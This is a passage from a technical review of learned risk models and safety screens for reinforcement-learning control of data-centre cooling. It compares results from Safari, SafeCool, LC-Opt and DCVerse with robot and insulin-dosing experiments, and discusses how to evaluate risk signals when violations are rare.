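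Koller and colleagues avoid this problem because their error bound holds for all actions at once, including whichever one the planner chooses. Natraj and colleagues avoid it in principle by measuring the worst error over every plan the planner might choose. In practice, they approximated this with 10 plans for each of 100 tasks. Doing the same on a cooling plant would mean trying 10 plans under the same weather and load, which isn't possible.

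A more practical option is to measure the model's errors only on actions that the controller chose, since those errors already include the effect of selection. The resulting margin is valid only while the planner stays the same. A more thorough search or a new energy price could make it too small.

### What a learned screen can claim without a proof

Even without these premises, software can limit the action itself, and a fixed final check like that of Zhong and colleagues blocks every action it rejects. The learned risk model in their robot controller reduced the share of collisions missed in simulation from 21% to 14%, which is useful but far from a guarantee that every collision will be caught.

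If a screen does not meet the premises of a proof, its record is the only evidence that it will keep future readings within limits. The designer can report how many violations the screen missed in tests, how well its probabilities matched the observed frequencies and how often the fallback took over. This record supports claims about risk only for similar weather, loads and equipment, and with the same planner. Gathering convincing evidence also takes a long time. If violations occur independently, a full year without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of three a year.

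## Results on simulated cooling plants

Much of the evidence on learned cooling controllers comes from simulated plants, including the evidence for pairing a transition model with a separate risk model. A simulator can test different controllers on the same year of weather without putting any servers at risk. It can also let the hall overheat, which produces the temperature violations that plant logs seldom contain.

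### SafeCool

SafeCool, the controller of Wan and colleagues, comes closest to the complete design. It is an actor-critic method that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). Its risk model estimates the negative effect of an action. For safety, SafeCool relies on model predictive control (MPC) and on exploration guided by the risk estimates.

In simulations that used a real record of computing load, SafeCool used up to 13.18% less cooling power than leading model-based learning methods for data centres. If cooling takes 30 to 40% of a data centre's energy, this best case would save about 4 to 5% of the total. The comparison is demanding because the other controllers were also trained to save energy.

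The figure measures energy, so it can't show whether the risk model made the plant safer. That would require running the controller with and without the risk model under the same weather and load, and counting violations in each case. The risk model may not have contributed much to the saving either. Screening only rules out actions, so the saving more likely came from better prediction and planning, although good risk estimates could have helped SafeCool explore more efficiently.

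### Safari: cloning the old controller, then correcting the new one

Wang and colleagues' controller, Safari, uses a model-free learner to propose a supply-air temperature and an airflow every 15 minutes, and a heat-balance model of the hall to check each proposal. It lacks the planner and learned risk model that SafeCool combines, so it is useful evidence about behaviour cloning and physics-based screening, but not about that combination.

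The tests used EnergyPlus, a standard program for simulating heat and energy use in buildings, with recorded weather from Singapore and Chicago. In the basic test, the simulated servers ran at half load overnight and full load from 8:00 to 18:00. Each controller learned for 50 days and then ran for a year with learning switched off. In this set-up, a learner restrained only by a penalty had caused more than 1,000 violations.

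Wang and colleagues first trained the learner to clone the simulator's built-in controller, which only holds the hall at a setpoint. The clone ran for three days without a violation. Violations appeared from the fourth day to about the twentieth, as the learner looked for better policies, but there were fewer in total than without cloning. Cloning doesn't restrict what the learner tries later, but it shortens training a lot. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found in a longer version of the work, *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that the cloned learner's reward levelled off after about 50 days, while a learner that started from scratch took about 400.

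The second safeguard is the smallest-change correction, which Safari applies whenever the heat-balance model predicts a temperature above 32 °C. The first three versions of Safari differ only in how they make that prediction.

Safari-1 assumes that the hall settles within 15 minutes. It uses the example hall's formula, with one coefficient fitted to past data. Safari-2 also takes account of the hall's present temperature T₀:

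T(t) = W + (T₀ − W)e^(−ft/m)

Here W is the temperature at which the hall would settle, f is the airflow and m is the mass of air in the hall. Safari-2 uses the average of T(t) over the 15 minutes as its prediction because the real supply air takes time to reach its new settings. Its search for a corrected action takes at most 0.2 seconds.

Averaging makes the check stricter when the hall is hot and more lenient when it is warming. If the example hall is at 33 °C and the learner proposes an action that would settle the temperature at 31.9 °C, Safari-1 accepts it, while Safari-2 predicts an average of 32.1 °C and requires more cooling. But if the hall is at 28 °C and the learner proposes cutting airflow to 7 kg a second, Safari-2 predicts an average of 31.4 °C and accepts the cut, even though the formula gives 32.2 °C by the end of the period.

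Both versions assume that the servers' power stays constant within each period. Safari-3 instead searches the load records for the steepest rise that has followed the current power level, and assumes that the same rise will happen next.

### Learning about unsafe states from safe data

Safari's most useful result for other designers is about the data a transition model needs. Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, to predict the hall's temperature from the proposed action and the previous 20 control periods. They used three sets of training data: ordinary operation under the built-in controller, random actions clipped to stay roughly within safe conditions, and unrestricted random actions. They then tested every model on randomly sampled data that included unsafe states.

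When trained on unrestricted random data, the network had an average error below 0.5 °C. Its error was much larger when it was trained on either of the safer datasets, because it predicted moves into unsafe states poorly. Safari-2's heat-balance model, fitted only to data from ordinary operation, had an average error below 0.9 °C.

The physical model could extrapolate because its equation already fixes how temperature depends on heat and airflow, leaving little to learn from data. A coefficient estimated at 21 °C therefore still works at 35 °C. The network had to learn the shape of that relationship from examples, and the safe data had none in the range that mattered. Clipped random actions did not fill this gap, although a designer might expect some exploration near the limit to be enough.

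However, the test favoured the physical model, because the simulated hall had one uniform air temperature, as Safari's equation assumes. The equation's errors outside the fitted range could be much larger in a real hall where hot exhaust leaks back to the intakes. The experiment shows that a correct equation extrapolates better than a network trained on safe data, but not how often a simple equation is correct enough.

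An error of 0.9 °C is also large for a screen that, like Safari's, keeps no safety margin.

### How many violations the correction prevented

Wang and colleagues compared Safari with three other approaches. One used only the penalty, a second switched to full cooling after each violation, and a third used the smallest-change rule with a linear model. On the plant with chilled-water cooling, the 50 days of learning gave these results, with some counts worked out from the reported percentages:

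| Controller | Violations | Three quarters of violations were smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | about 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Full cooling after a violation | about 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Correction with a linear model | about 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Safari-1 | about 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Safari-2 | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The penalty-only learner had about 500 violations here, fewer than in the worst of the earlier tests. It appears to have started from the cloned policy like the others, so the 99% reduction comes mainly from the correction rather than cloning.

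Correction with a poor model reduced the size of violations much more than their number. This makes sense because the correction stops at the predicted limit, so a small error puts the hall slightly over it. On a second plant, which cools the air directly with refrigerant, Safari-1 had over a third more violations than the penalty-only learner, although they were much smaller. Safari-2 cut violations there by 94.5%.

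The 94.5 to 99% reduction in violations is relative to a learner that had no effective protection. Wang and colleagues give no violation count for the built-in controller, but they describe conventional controllers as safe in practice, so an operator who replaced one with Safari would probably see a few more violations during learning.

A harder test used six days of load records from 4,000 real servers. Wang and colleagues took the steepest rises in power from the first four days and ran the simulation repeatedly on the last two:

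| Controller | Average total power | Violations | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | 110.7 kW | not reported | not reported |
| Penalty only | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Safari-2 | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Safari-3 | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

Safari-3 used 3.4% more power than the unprotected learner and had about 0.5% as many violations, which is a very good trade-off. But its protection depends on the next surge being no steeper than those of the previous four days, and a new type of computing job could easily cause a steeper one.

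### Where Safari's energy saving came from

Across the two plants and climates in the basic test, the whole data centre, including the servers, used 22.7 to 26.6% less power with Safari-2 than with the built-in controller. If the saving had come from cooling alone, and cooling took 30 to 40% of the total, Safari-2 would have had to cut cooling power by 57 to 89%.

Much of the saving came from the servers' own fans. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty-only learner cut the servers' power use by more than 20% compared with the built-in controller. It supplied less air but made it colder, and the simulated servers slow their fans in cold air. The fans must have used over a fifth of the servers' power under the built-in controller to account for a cut of that size. A data centre with more efficient server fans would save less.

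Running close to the safety limit also contributed little to the saving. In the test year, both Safari and the built-in controller kept the hall near the 21 °C target. The year-long test therefore measured energy use under conditions that required little correction, and the violation counts come from the learning phase. The penalty-only learner had also shown its largest relative saving at this target, though it saved at least 20% at every target from 20 to 24 °C.

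### Two halls, and a hall with uneven temperatures

In the longer version of the work, Wang and colleagues tested Safari on more difficult plants. When two halls with targets of 21 and 23 °C shared one cooling system, the saving fell to 18–19%, and each hall's temperature varied more than in the single-hall test. They suggest giving each hall its own learner.

Wang and colleagues also built a fourth version, Safari-4, for halls where the temperature differs from place to place. Its test hall had 299 servers in two rows, and an airflow simulator divided the air into 396,032 cells. The simulator is far too slow to check actions during operation, so they ran it 96 times in advance and extracted five basic temperature patterns. Safari-4 predicts how much of each pattern an action will produce and adds the patterns together in those amounts. On 36 further simulated cases, the average error was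 about 0.5 °C.

In this hall, the difference between the supply air and exhaust temperatures was limited to 20 °C. During a month of learning, the better of two variants kept the difference almost entirely within the limit. Safari-4 used about 14% less power than a PID controller. A learner with no safety terms saved 15.2% but often broke the limit.

This is the most realistic of the Safari tests, and its saving is the smallest. Several things changed at once, so the uneven temperatures may not explain the small saving. The PID controller held the difference at 18 °C, only two degrees inside the limit, which left less waste for a learned controller to remove. The hall had panels that stop hot exhaust from mixing with cold air, so the test still left out a common cause of hot spots.

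### LC-Opt and the Frontier supercomputer

More recent work often uses a digital twin, a simulator fitted to one plant. In the stricter sense of the term, the simulator is also updated continuously from the plant's sensors. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public test environment based on a digital twin of the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. The controller can set the temperature and flow of the coolant, the valves that divide it among groups of servers, and the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers.

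The baseline follows a common rule from building control. It raises the coolant setpoint by 0.1 °C whenever no cabinet needs more cooling, and lowers it by 0.3 °C per request when there are at least two requests. Naug and colleagues compared it with learned controllers on a plant with five cabinets and two towers:

| Controller | Time with servers at 20 to 40 °C | Cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
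| Rules only | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned tower control, rules elsewhere | 79.2% | 246 kW |
| Learned coolant control without valves | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| Learned coolant control with valves | 77.1% | 217 kW |
| Best fully learned controller | 95.6% | 207 kW |

The best controller improved both measures and cut tower power by 13%. It learned to send more coolant to servers producing more heat, while the rules wasted cooling on idle ones. It also worked on larger plants without retraining, though at 15 cabinets it used 2% more tower power than the rules.

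One of the partly learned controllers used more power than the rules, and another kept the servers in range less of the time. Performance also depended on the learning algorithm. The results above come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free method. With soft actor-critic, another standard method, the best controller kept the servers in range 84.3% of the time, and the controller that learned only tower control did so 44.6% of the time.

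None of these controllers had a risk model or an action screen. Even the best one left server temperatures outside the range for about an hour a day. The rules did so for five and a half hours, so they were a weak baseline for temperature control. Naug and colleagues had adapted them from a guideline that wasn't written for data centres.

Naug and colleagues do plan to add safeguards before any live use. Their plan has four stages:

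1. Train the controller in simulation and develop rules that stop it from breaking limits on temperature or power.
2. Test the controller and the digital twin on a small physical cooling system.
3. Run the controller in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, where it receives live readings and logs its decisions but doesn't carry them out.
4. Give it supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant, then extend its control gradually.

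The order is sensible, but shadow mode is a limited test. It can reveal absurd proposals, missing readings and software faults, but not what the proposals would have done, because the old controller is still running the plant. If the shadow controller proposes a 30% cut in airflow and the hall stays at 28 °C, the hall may have stayed there only because nobody made the cut. The first real evidence about the new actions comes from the small physical system and from stage four.

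### Trying each action in a digital twin first

Zhang and colleagues' platform, DCVerse, uses a digital twin during operation as well as for training. Several learned policies each propose an action, and the twin simulates the results. If an action would break a limit, the platform replaces it with the nearest safe one. It then picks the best candidate, which a human expert may approve before it reaches the plant. DCVerse therefore screens actions with a transition model and no separate estimate of risk.

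Zhang and colleagues built their digital twin in EnergyPlus and fitted it to measurements from a working data centre. Its average error was 0.97% for the temperature of the air returning to the cooling units and 1.86% for the cooling plant's total power. In the tests, policies that controlled only the air units saved 3.08% compared with industry-standard rules, and policies that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. The air entering the servers always stayed between 18 and 27 °C, and humidity stayed within its limits.

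The abstract describes case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, but Zhang and colleagues measured these savings in the twin. They also used the twin to train the policies, discard the bad ones, and select and evaluate the best one. If the twin underestimates how much a hall warms at low airflow, training will favour low airflow and the final test will not detect the error. Selecting the best of many policies makes this more likely, for the same reason that a planner tends to exploit its model's errors.

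The 1.86% error in total power is almost half the size of the 4.09% saving. Some of the error cancels because both controllers ran in the same twin. But an error that affects only the new settings doesn't cancel, and the fit to past measurements provides little information about settings the old controller rarely used. A second simulator, built separately and used only for the final test, would be a better check.

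### How the baseline changes the saving

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) shows how much a plant can save without any learning. Jadhav and Liu built their own model of Frontier's cooling and applied it to 47,186 records from 2023. Frontier's pumps ran at fixed speeds that changed with the season, and the median flow was 1.5 times what the temperature limit required. Since pump power varies roughly with the cube of flow, this flow takes about 3.4 times the necessary pump power.

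A one-line formula for the minimum safe flow cut total cooling energy by 20.4%. Also adjusting the supply temperature with an ordinary optimisation routine raised the saving to 30.1%. Limits on how fast pumps and temperatures could change reduced the saving to 27.8%. With these rate limits, the returning water exceeded the planned maximum of 42 °C in nine records, all with the pumps already at full capacity, but it never reached the equipment's limit of 45 °C.

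A learned controller tested against those fixed-speed pumps could therefore show a saving of over 20% even if it did no better than a formula. The same effect appears in *Optimal Dynamic Thermal Management for Data Center via Soft Actor-Critic*, where one simulated controller used 32.23% less energy than PID control, 9.86% less than MPC and 1.83% less than PPO. If all the figures come from the same runs, MPC alone saved about 25% compared with PID, so most of the 32.23% saving was available without reinforcement learning.

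The savings in this section also have different denominators:

| Source | Saving | Share of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | up to 13.18% | cooling power | other model-based learners |
| Wang and colleagues, Safari-2 | 22.7 to 26.6% | whole data centre | controller that holds 21 °C |
| Wang and colleagues, Safari-4 | about 14% | whole data centre | PID near the limit |
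| Naug and colleagues | 13% | cooling-tower power | adapted building rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 4.09% | cooling system | industry-standard rules |
| Jadhav and Liu | 27.8% | cooling energy | fixed-speed pumps |

These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the methods. A fair comparison would run every controller on the same plant with the same temperature limit, and include well-tuned rules and ordinary MPC. It would also report each controller's violations of that limit, because a controller can save energy by accepting more risk. Such comparisons are easy to run in simulation, so there is little reason to leave out a strong baseline.

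### What the simulators leave out

A simulator that gives a whole hall one air temperature can't represent hot spots. It records no violation at 28 °C, although a rack in a real hall with that average might be drawing in air at 34 °C. Safari-4's airflow model addresses this for one layout, but someone has to rebuild and recheck such a model whenever racks move or a panel goes missing.

The simulated sensors are also usually perfect. In the Safari tests, for example, the learner had exact readings of the hall's temperature and the servers' power. EnergyPlus also can't reproduce a computing job that reaches full heat output in two seconds, because it updates the hall's temperature at most once a minute.

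The published tests of Safari, LC-Opt and DCVerse varied the weather, the load or the size of the plant, but reported no results with a failed pump, a stuck valve or a clogged filter. Such faults are easy to simulate once someone has thought of them, and adding them would also test the fallback, which hardly matters when all the equipment works.

Jadhav and Liu's digital twin predicted the returning water's temperature with a typical error of 0.6 to 0.9 °C, but this close match to plant data is weak evidence that the model would be accurate under new settings. The predictions were based on recorded heat loads, which the dataset's compilers had calculated from the same temperatures and flows. To avoid simply reversing that calculation, Jadhav and Liu assumed a slightly lower heat capacity for the coolant. This makes the predicted temperature rise about 6% too large, or 0.8 °C in the busiest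 loop, which accounts for nearly all of the error there. Jadhav and Liu also describe their model of the cooling-tower fans as approximate, and those fans used 73% of the baseline's cooling energy.

Simulation is more useful for ruling controllers out than for approving them. There is little reason to trust a learner with a real data hall if it overheats a simplified one hundreds of times, but a learner that never overheats the simplified hall may have succeeded only because the simulator left out the difficult cases. Some of those cases have to be tested on physical equipment, such as the 22-server testbed that Zhan and colleagues used alongside their production trials.

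Wang and colleagues doubt that any version of Safari can guarantee zero violations, because the servers' future heat is uncertain. They suggest a backup system outside the learned controller that checks the temperature every second or so and, if the hall nears the limit, starts a standby cooling unit and sends its cold air straight to the hot zone. The backup wouldn't depend on the heat-balance model or the learner, but it would still need working sensors and, in a chilled-water plant, working chillers.

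## Experiments that compare risk signals

None of the cooling simulations above compared a learned risk model with the transition model's uncertainty while keeping the planner the same. The closest comparisons use simulated robots and patients, so only some of their results apply to a cooling plant.

### One planner and four risk signals

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a separate project from Safari, reports the most direct comparison of risk signals. A simulated robot has to cross a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It has a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, but no sensor that measures how the obstacles move. A run ends when the robot reaches its goal or hits something.

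Wang first tested whether a more accurate transition model made the robot safer. Four models learned from the same 200 runs. An MPC planner then used each model to compare 50 ten-step plans by how close to the goal they would end. Each model controlled the robot for 200 runs:

| Transition model | Squared error, ten steps ahead | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.72 | 12% |
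| Ensemble of three | 0.90 | 38% |
| Physics plus a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Plain network | 1.47 | 14% |

The three single models earned statistically equivalent rewards, although the least accurate had twice the error of the most accurate. Training the plain network on 400 runs instead of 25 cut its error by 70%, but collisions fell only from 16% to 14%. Wang attributes this to errors that are shared by every plan and so don't change how the plans rank.

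A cooling controller that compares predictions with a fixed limit needs accurate temperature predictions as well as a correct ranking of plans. If the model underpredicts every plan's temperature by 1 °C, the planner still ranks the plans correctly, but a plan that reaches 32.5 °C passes a 32 °C screen because its predicted temperature is 31.5 °C.

In the second experiment, Wang kept the model and planner fixed and added λ × risk to each plan's cost. The risk term was one of four signals:

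- **Model uncertainty:** how much the predictions vary along the plan.
- **Collision predictor:** a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision.
- **Time to collision:** the predicted time until an obstacle is within 0.4 m.
- **Distance:** the smallest predicted lidar reading along the plan.

The comparison used the same 200 starting positions and obstacle layouts for every signal. The last row of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance).

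| | Uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, λ = 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Collisions, λ = 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| Collisions, λ = 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.97 | not reported | 1.00 |

Penalising uncertainty clearly didn't reduce collisions, but the evidence that it increased them is weaker. Collisions rose from 52 to 68 per 200 runs, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the two sets of runs were independent. Wang reports a significance test only for uncertainty against the collision predictor, and the result strongly favours the predictor.

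The other results also need some caution. Wang describes the collision predictor's improvement as an order of magnitude, but a fall from 26% to 14% is roughly a halving. The perfect AUROC for distance is almost guaranteed, because the simulator defines a collision by distance. The planner computed distance and time to collision from the obstacles' current positions, whereas the collision predictor's listed inputs are only the robot's own position, heading, speeds and action. Since the obstacles start in new random places in every run, it is hard to see how a network with those inputs could reach 0.97, and someone should try to replicate that result.

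For a cooling plant, the distance signal corresponds to the gap between the predicted peak temperature and the limit. Time to collision corresponds to the time until the hall reaches 32 °C, which was about eight and a half minutes for the 30% airflow cut in the example hall. Both depend more on the transition model than their counterparts did in Wang's arena, because a lidar measures where the obstacles are now, while the hall's temperature in 15 minutes has to be predicted. The 1% collision rate therefore probably overstates how well a direct reading would work for cooling.

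### Why penalising uncertainty failed

Wang found a correlation of only 0.108 between the models' uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle across about 50,000 states. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The models were most uncertain in open areas where they had little data, while obstacles that the robot had already detected were fairly predictable. The planner therefore chose narrow gaps over open floor when it avoided uncertainty. Uncertainty also changes too gradually to match the abrupt change in danger at an obstacle's edge.

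Wang limits the claim to tasks where the sensors miss something important and the cost jumps at a boundary. Uncertainty penalties work better where the sensors capture the whole state and everything changes smoothly. A cooling plant has features of both. Its sensors miss some quantities, such as wall temperatures and the next computing job, but its temperatures change smoothly. Its old controller also rarely let the hall get hot, so the logs contain little data from the dangerous range. Uncertainty and danger should therefore overlap more than they did in the arena.

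*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) presents CLUE, a controller that plans with a Gaussian process. CLUE discards every plan whose first step is too uncertain, and a rule-based controller takes over if no plan remains. In simulations of an office building in three US cities in January and July, CLUE had 12.07% fewer comfort violations on average than earlier model-based learners, with comparable energy savings. Without the uncertainty-based control, CLUE did worse than an earlier controller that used an ensemble.

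CLUE's fallback may explain much of the difference from Wang's result. Wang's planner could only switch to another learned plan, while CLUE could hand over to a conventional controller. Some of CLUE's improvement may have come simply from using that controller more often. An experiment that hands over equally often, but at random times, would test this.

The uncertainty signal was also imprecise. In Tucson in July, it flagged almost every prediction that was wrong by more than 1 °C, but fewer than 4% of the flagged predictions were that wrong. For cooling, uncertainty seems useful for deciding when to hand over to a trusted controller, but not for measuring danger.

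### Risk-gated reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues use a learned risk estimate both to value actions and to screen them. Five networks each estimate an action's long-run value. If Q⁺ is the highest estimate, Q⁻ the lowest and ρ the predicted risk of a violation in the near future, then

value = (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻

If the estimates range from 4 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.1 has a value of 9.4, and one with a risk of 0.2 has a value of 8.8. The controller discards actions with a risk above 0.25 and picks the remaining action with the highest value. If none remain, it picks the action with the lowest risk.

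Only actions with a risk of at most 0.25 pass the threshold, so the formula never gives the lowest estimate more than a quarter of the weight. The controller therefore relies mostly on its most optimistic network, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. A cooling controller would need to give the lowest estimate more weight.

The main test was on insulin dosing for virtual patients with diabetes. The problem has some similarity to cooling, because insulin acts slowly and the controller can't observe how a meal is being absorbed, just as a cooling controller may not know which computing job comes next. After a month of training, each controller ran for 14 days. The table gives the percentage of time that blood glucose was within 70 to 180 mg/dL, below it or above it:

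| Controller | Adults: within | Below | Above | Adolescents: within | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| PPO with safety terms | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Planner that tracks hidden states | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

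The risk-gated controller kept glucose in range longest in both groups, and it ran about nine times as fast as the planner that tracks hidden states. But its adult patients spent about twice as long with low glucose as those under PPO, which had no safety mechanism. Low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose, so a designer who cared most about preventing it might choose another controller. The 1.6-point lead over PID in adults is also small compared with the variation between patients, which was 12 points or more.

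Liu and colleagues also tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks. Compared with PPO, it cut the safety cost from 110 to 37 on the first and from 278 to 106 on the second, but reward fell by more than half on both. Several other methods had lower costs on the second task. One of them, PCPO, had a cost of only 6 on the first, but its reward there was negative. Liu and colleagues' method had the best ratio of reward to cost, but that ratio isn't much use to a cooling operator, because a controller that saves a lot of energy per violation can still overheat the hall too often.

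These experiments don't isolate the effect of the risk signal, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the same controller without it. The closest evidence of its effect is that a looser risk threshold could substantially increase the time with low glucose. Hand-written rules also blocked insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, so the learned signal wasn't the only protection.

They also do not show that high risk scores preceded harm. The predicted risk had a correlation of 0.998 with a score calculated afterwards, but that score used the same risk formula, with the real next reading in place of the predicted one. The correlation therefore shows that the network predicted the next reading well.

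### Searching for a safer plan after an alarm

Deng and colleagues use risk to decide when to replan. Their method, Risk-Triggered Search, controls simulated robots from camera images:

1. A trained policy proposes a plan.
2. A transition model predicts what the plan would lead to, and a risk model scores each part of the prediction.
3. If every part passes, the robot follows the plan unchanged.
4. If any part fails, a cross-entropy search scores 385 plans and picks the one closest to the original among those that pass.
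5. If no plan passes, the robot stops or takes a low-risk plan, depending on the task.

The alarm and the search use the same risk test, so a search would return the original plan whenever that plan passed. Skipping those searches cut computing time by 18 to 70% and changed none of the actions in 1,968 paired runs. A cooling controller gains little from this because it has minutes to compute. But operators may like a method that leaves a familiar controller alone until an alarm goes off. The method would save energy only if the policy that proposes the plans is already efficient.

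The table compares the original policy, Risk-Triggered Search, and a rival method that responds to an alarm by minimising only risk. A safe arrival means reaching the goal without a violation.

| Task | Safe arrivals: policy | Search | Rival | Runs with violations: policy | Search | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.5% | 88.2% | 74.7% | 21.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Robot arm | 8.5% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 84.5% | 37.8% | 22.0% |
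| Unseen mazes | 50.0% | 77.3% | 58.1% | 50.0% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Moving a cube | 97.5% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Pushing a block | 75.6% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 14.9% |

The competing method had fewer violations than Risk-Triggered Search on all five tasks, so it is better if the only aim is to prevent harm. Risk-Triggered Search reached the goal safely more often on four of the tasks. It made almost no difference on the block-pushing task, which requires constant contact.

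Two further tests isolate the risk signal better. In one, Deng and colleagues trained risk models of equal size on different inputs and measured how well each ranked plans that started from the same image. A model given only the present state had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, because its input was the same for every plan. Adding the proposed actions raised the AUROC to at most 0.547, while using the transition model's predictions raised it to 0.791. A cooling screen should therefore probably also use the predicted result of each action, even though the risk and transition models can then share mistakes.

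In the other experiment, they allowed a search at no more than half of the decisions and varied what triggered it. The robot arm arrived safely in 49% of runs with risk alarms, 32% with a fixed timer and 25% with random timing. In the two-room task, the alarm and the timer tied.

Performance on unseen layouts depended on how the risk model received the map. With a compressed summary of the map image, 53% of runs arrived safely and 47% had violations, compared with 78% and 3% when the model received a detailed view of the obstacles around each predicted position. These figures come from 64 development tasks, while the results in the table come from separate maps.

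A similar problem could arise when an operator moves racks. A risk model that takes local temperatures and rack positions as inputs is more likely to work after the move than one that has learned a single layout. Poor sensor data can also make the screen less effective. With blurred images in the two-room task, Risk-Triggered Search arrived safely less often than the unscreened policy (56.5% against 62.0%), and the number of times no plan passed the screen rose from 25 to 217.

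A controller that estimates the outcome of every option also has to give up less often. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, tested this on simulated robots with damaged legs. One model only scored which route to choose, while others predicted whether the robot could complete each route. With the same 5% limit on choosing routes that the robot couldn't reliably complete, a four-legged robot declined about 32% of missions with the first model and 7 to 8% with the others. A cooling controller with a risk estimate for each action could likewise increase its airflow from 7 to 8 kg a second instead of handing over to its fallback. The 5% guarantee didn't extend to new kinds of mission or to more severe damage.

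### How to test a risk signal before using it

Wang proposes that designers compare a risk signal with real outcomes in records the signal wasn't trained on, and reject it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUROC is below 0.65. The uncertainty signal would have failed both tests. But the rule doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation, so designers also have to check that higher scores mean more danger.

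A risk model with a high AUROC can still miss most hazardous plans at some alarm thresholds. On the block-pushing task, the risk model of Deng and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.985. At one threshold, it rejected none of 242 safe plans but caught only 3.5% of the hazardous ones. At a more sensitive threshold, it caught 96.5% but rejected 17 of the safe plans, and safe arrivals fell by 1.3 percentage points.

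The choice of cases also affects the score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a good overall AUROC may come from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. In a cooling system, a risk model that output only the outdoor temperature would rate July as riskier than January and might score well, but it couldn't distinguish a safe fan speed from a dangerous one. The designer should therefore compare actions under similar weather and load.

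Experiments should count only warnings that arrive early enough to act on. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The score fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had recognised it. A cooling alarm at 31.9 °C could similarly look accurate but leave the fallback no time to act.

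The designer needs to test calibration separately, by grouping actions with similar predicted risk and counting the violations in each group. Among 1,000 independent actions with a predicted risk of 1%, about ten should lead to a violation, though any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with good calibration.

The designer also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a break-even rate for robots that stop and restart after an alarm. In simplified form, it is

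highest worthwhile false-alarm rate = d · p/(1 − p) · (saving per caught failure ÷ cost per false alarm)

Here p is the share of cases that would fail, and d is the share of failures caught. In the main tests, the limit on false alarms was only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs, even for a detector that caught every failure. Real monitors raised far more. With thresholds chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate on validation data, one monitor had a rate of about 7% on new data and another had 26.5%.

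A cooling plant can probably tolerate more false alarms than a robot can, because overheating is far worse than a wasted attempt. If one decision in 10,000 would overheat the hall, the alarm catches all of them, and preventing one is worth 1,000 unnecessary fallbacks, the alarm breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

### Why rare violations make testing hard

The hall that overheats once a year would produce about ten violations in ten years, enough for only a rough estimate of AUROC. If the true value were 0.9, the estimate could easily be off by 0.13, and measuring it to within 0.05 would take about 65 violations. Even after hundreds of trials, early results can be unreliable. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports that one robot task looked clearly unsuitable for automatic correction after 324 paired runs but was borderline after 972.

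Repeated tuning makes the problem worse, because each attempt gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) limits the number of attempts and divides the permitted error among them. With five attempts and a total error of 5%, each test is allowed a 1% chance of wrongly passing a controller. Each attempt also needs fresh validation data, which a plant with few violations lacks.

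Tests on simulated failures can be misleading. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), risk models for a robot that guides wires through blood vessels detected 99.3 to 100% of simulated failures. On a physical test bench, predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs, often past the warning threshold.

Other records can partly replace violations. *ReAP* (2026) sets its alarm thresholds using only successful runs. The same approach would let a cooling designer control false alarms with ordinary logs, but it wouldn't show how many violations the alarm misses. *ValueFormer* (2026) adds the moments when human operators took control of a robot, which raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. Manual overrides in cooling plants could serve the same purpose. But *ValueFormer*'s test labels also came from the operators, so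 the higher score shows agreement with their decisions, and operators can intervene unnecessarily or miss a real danger.

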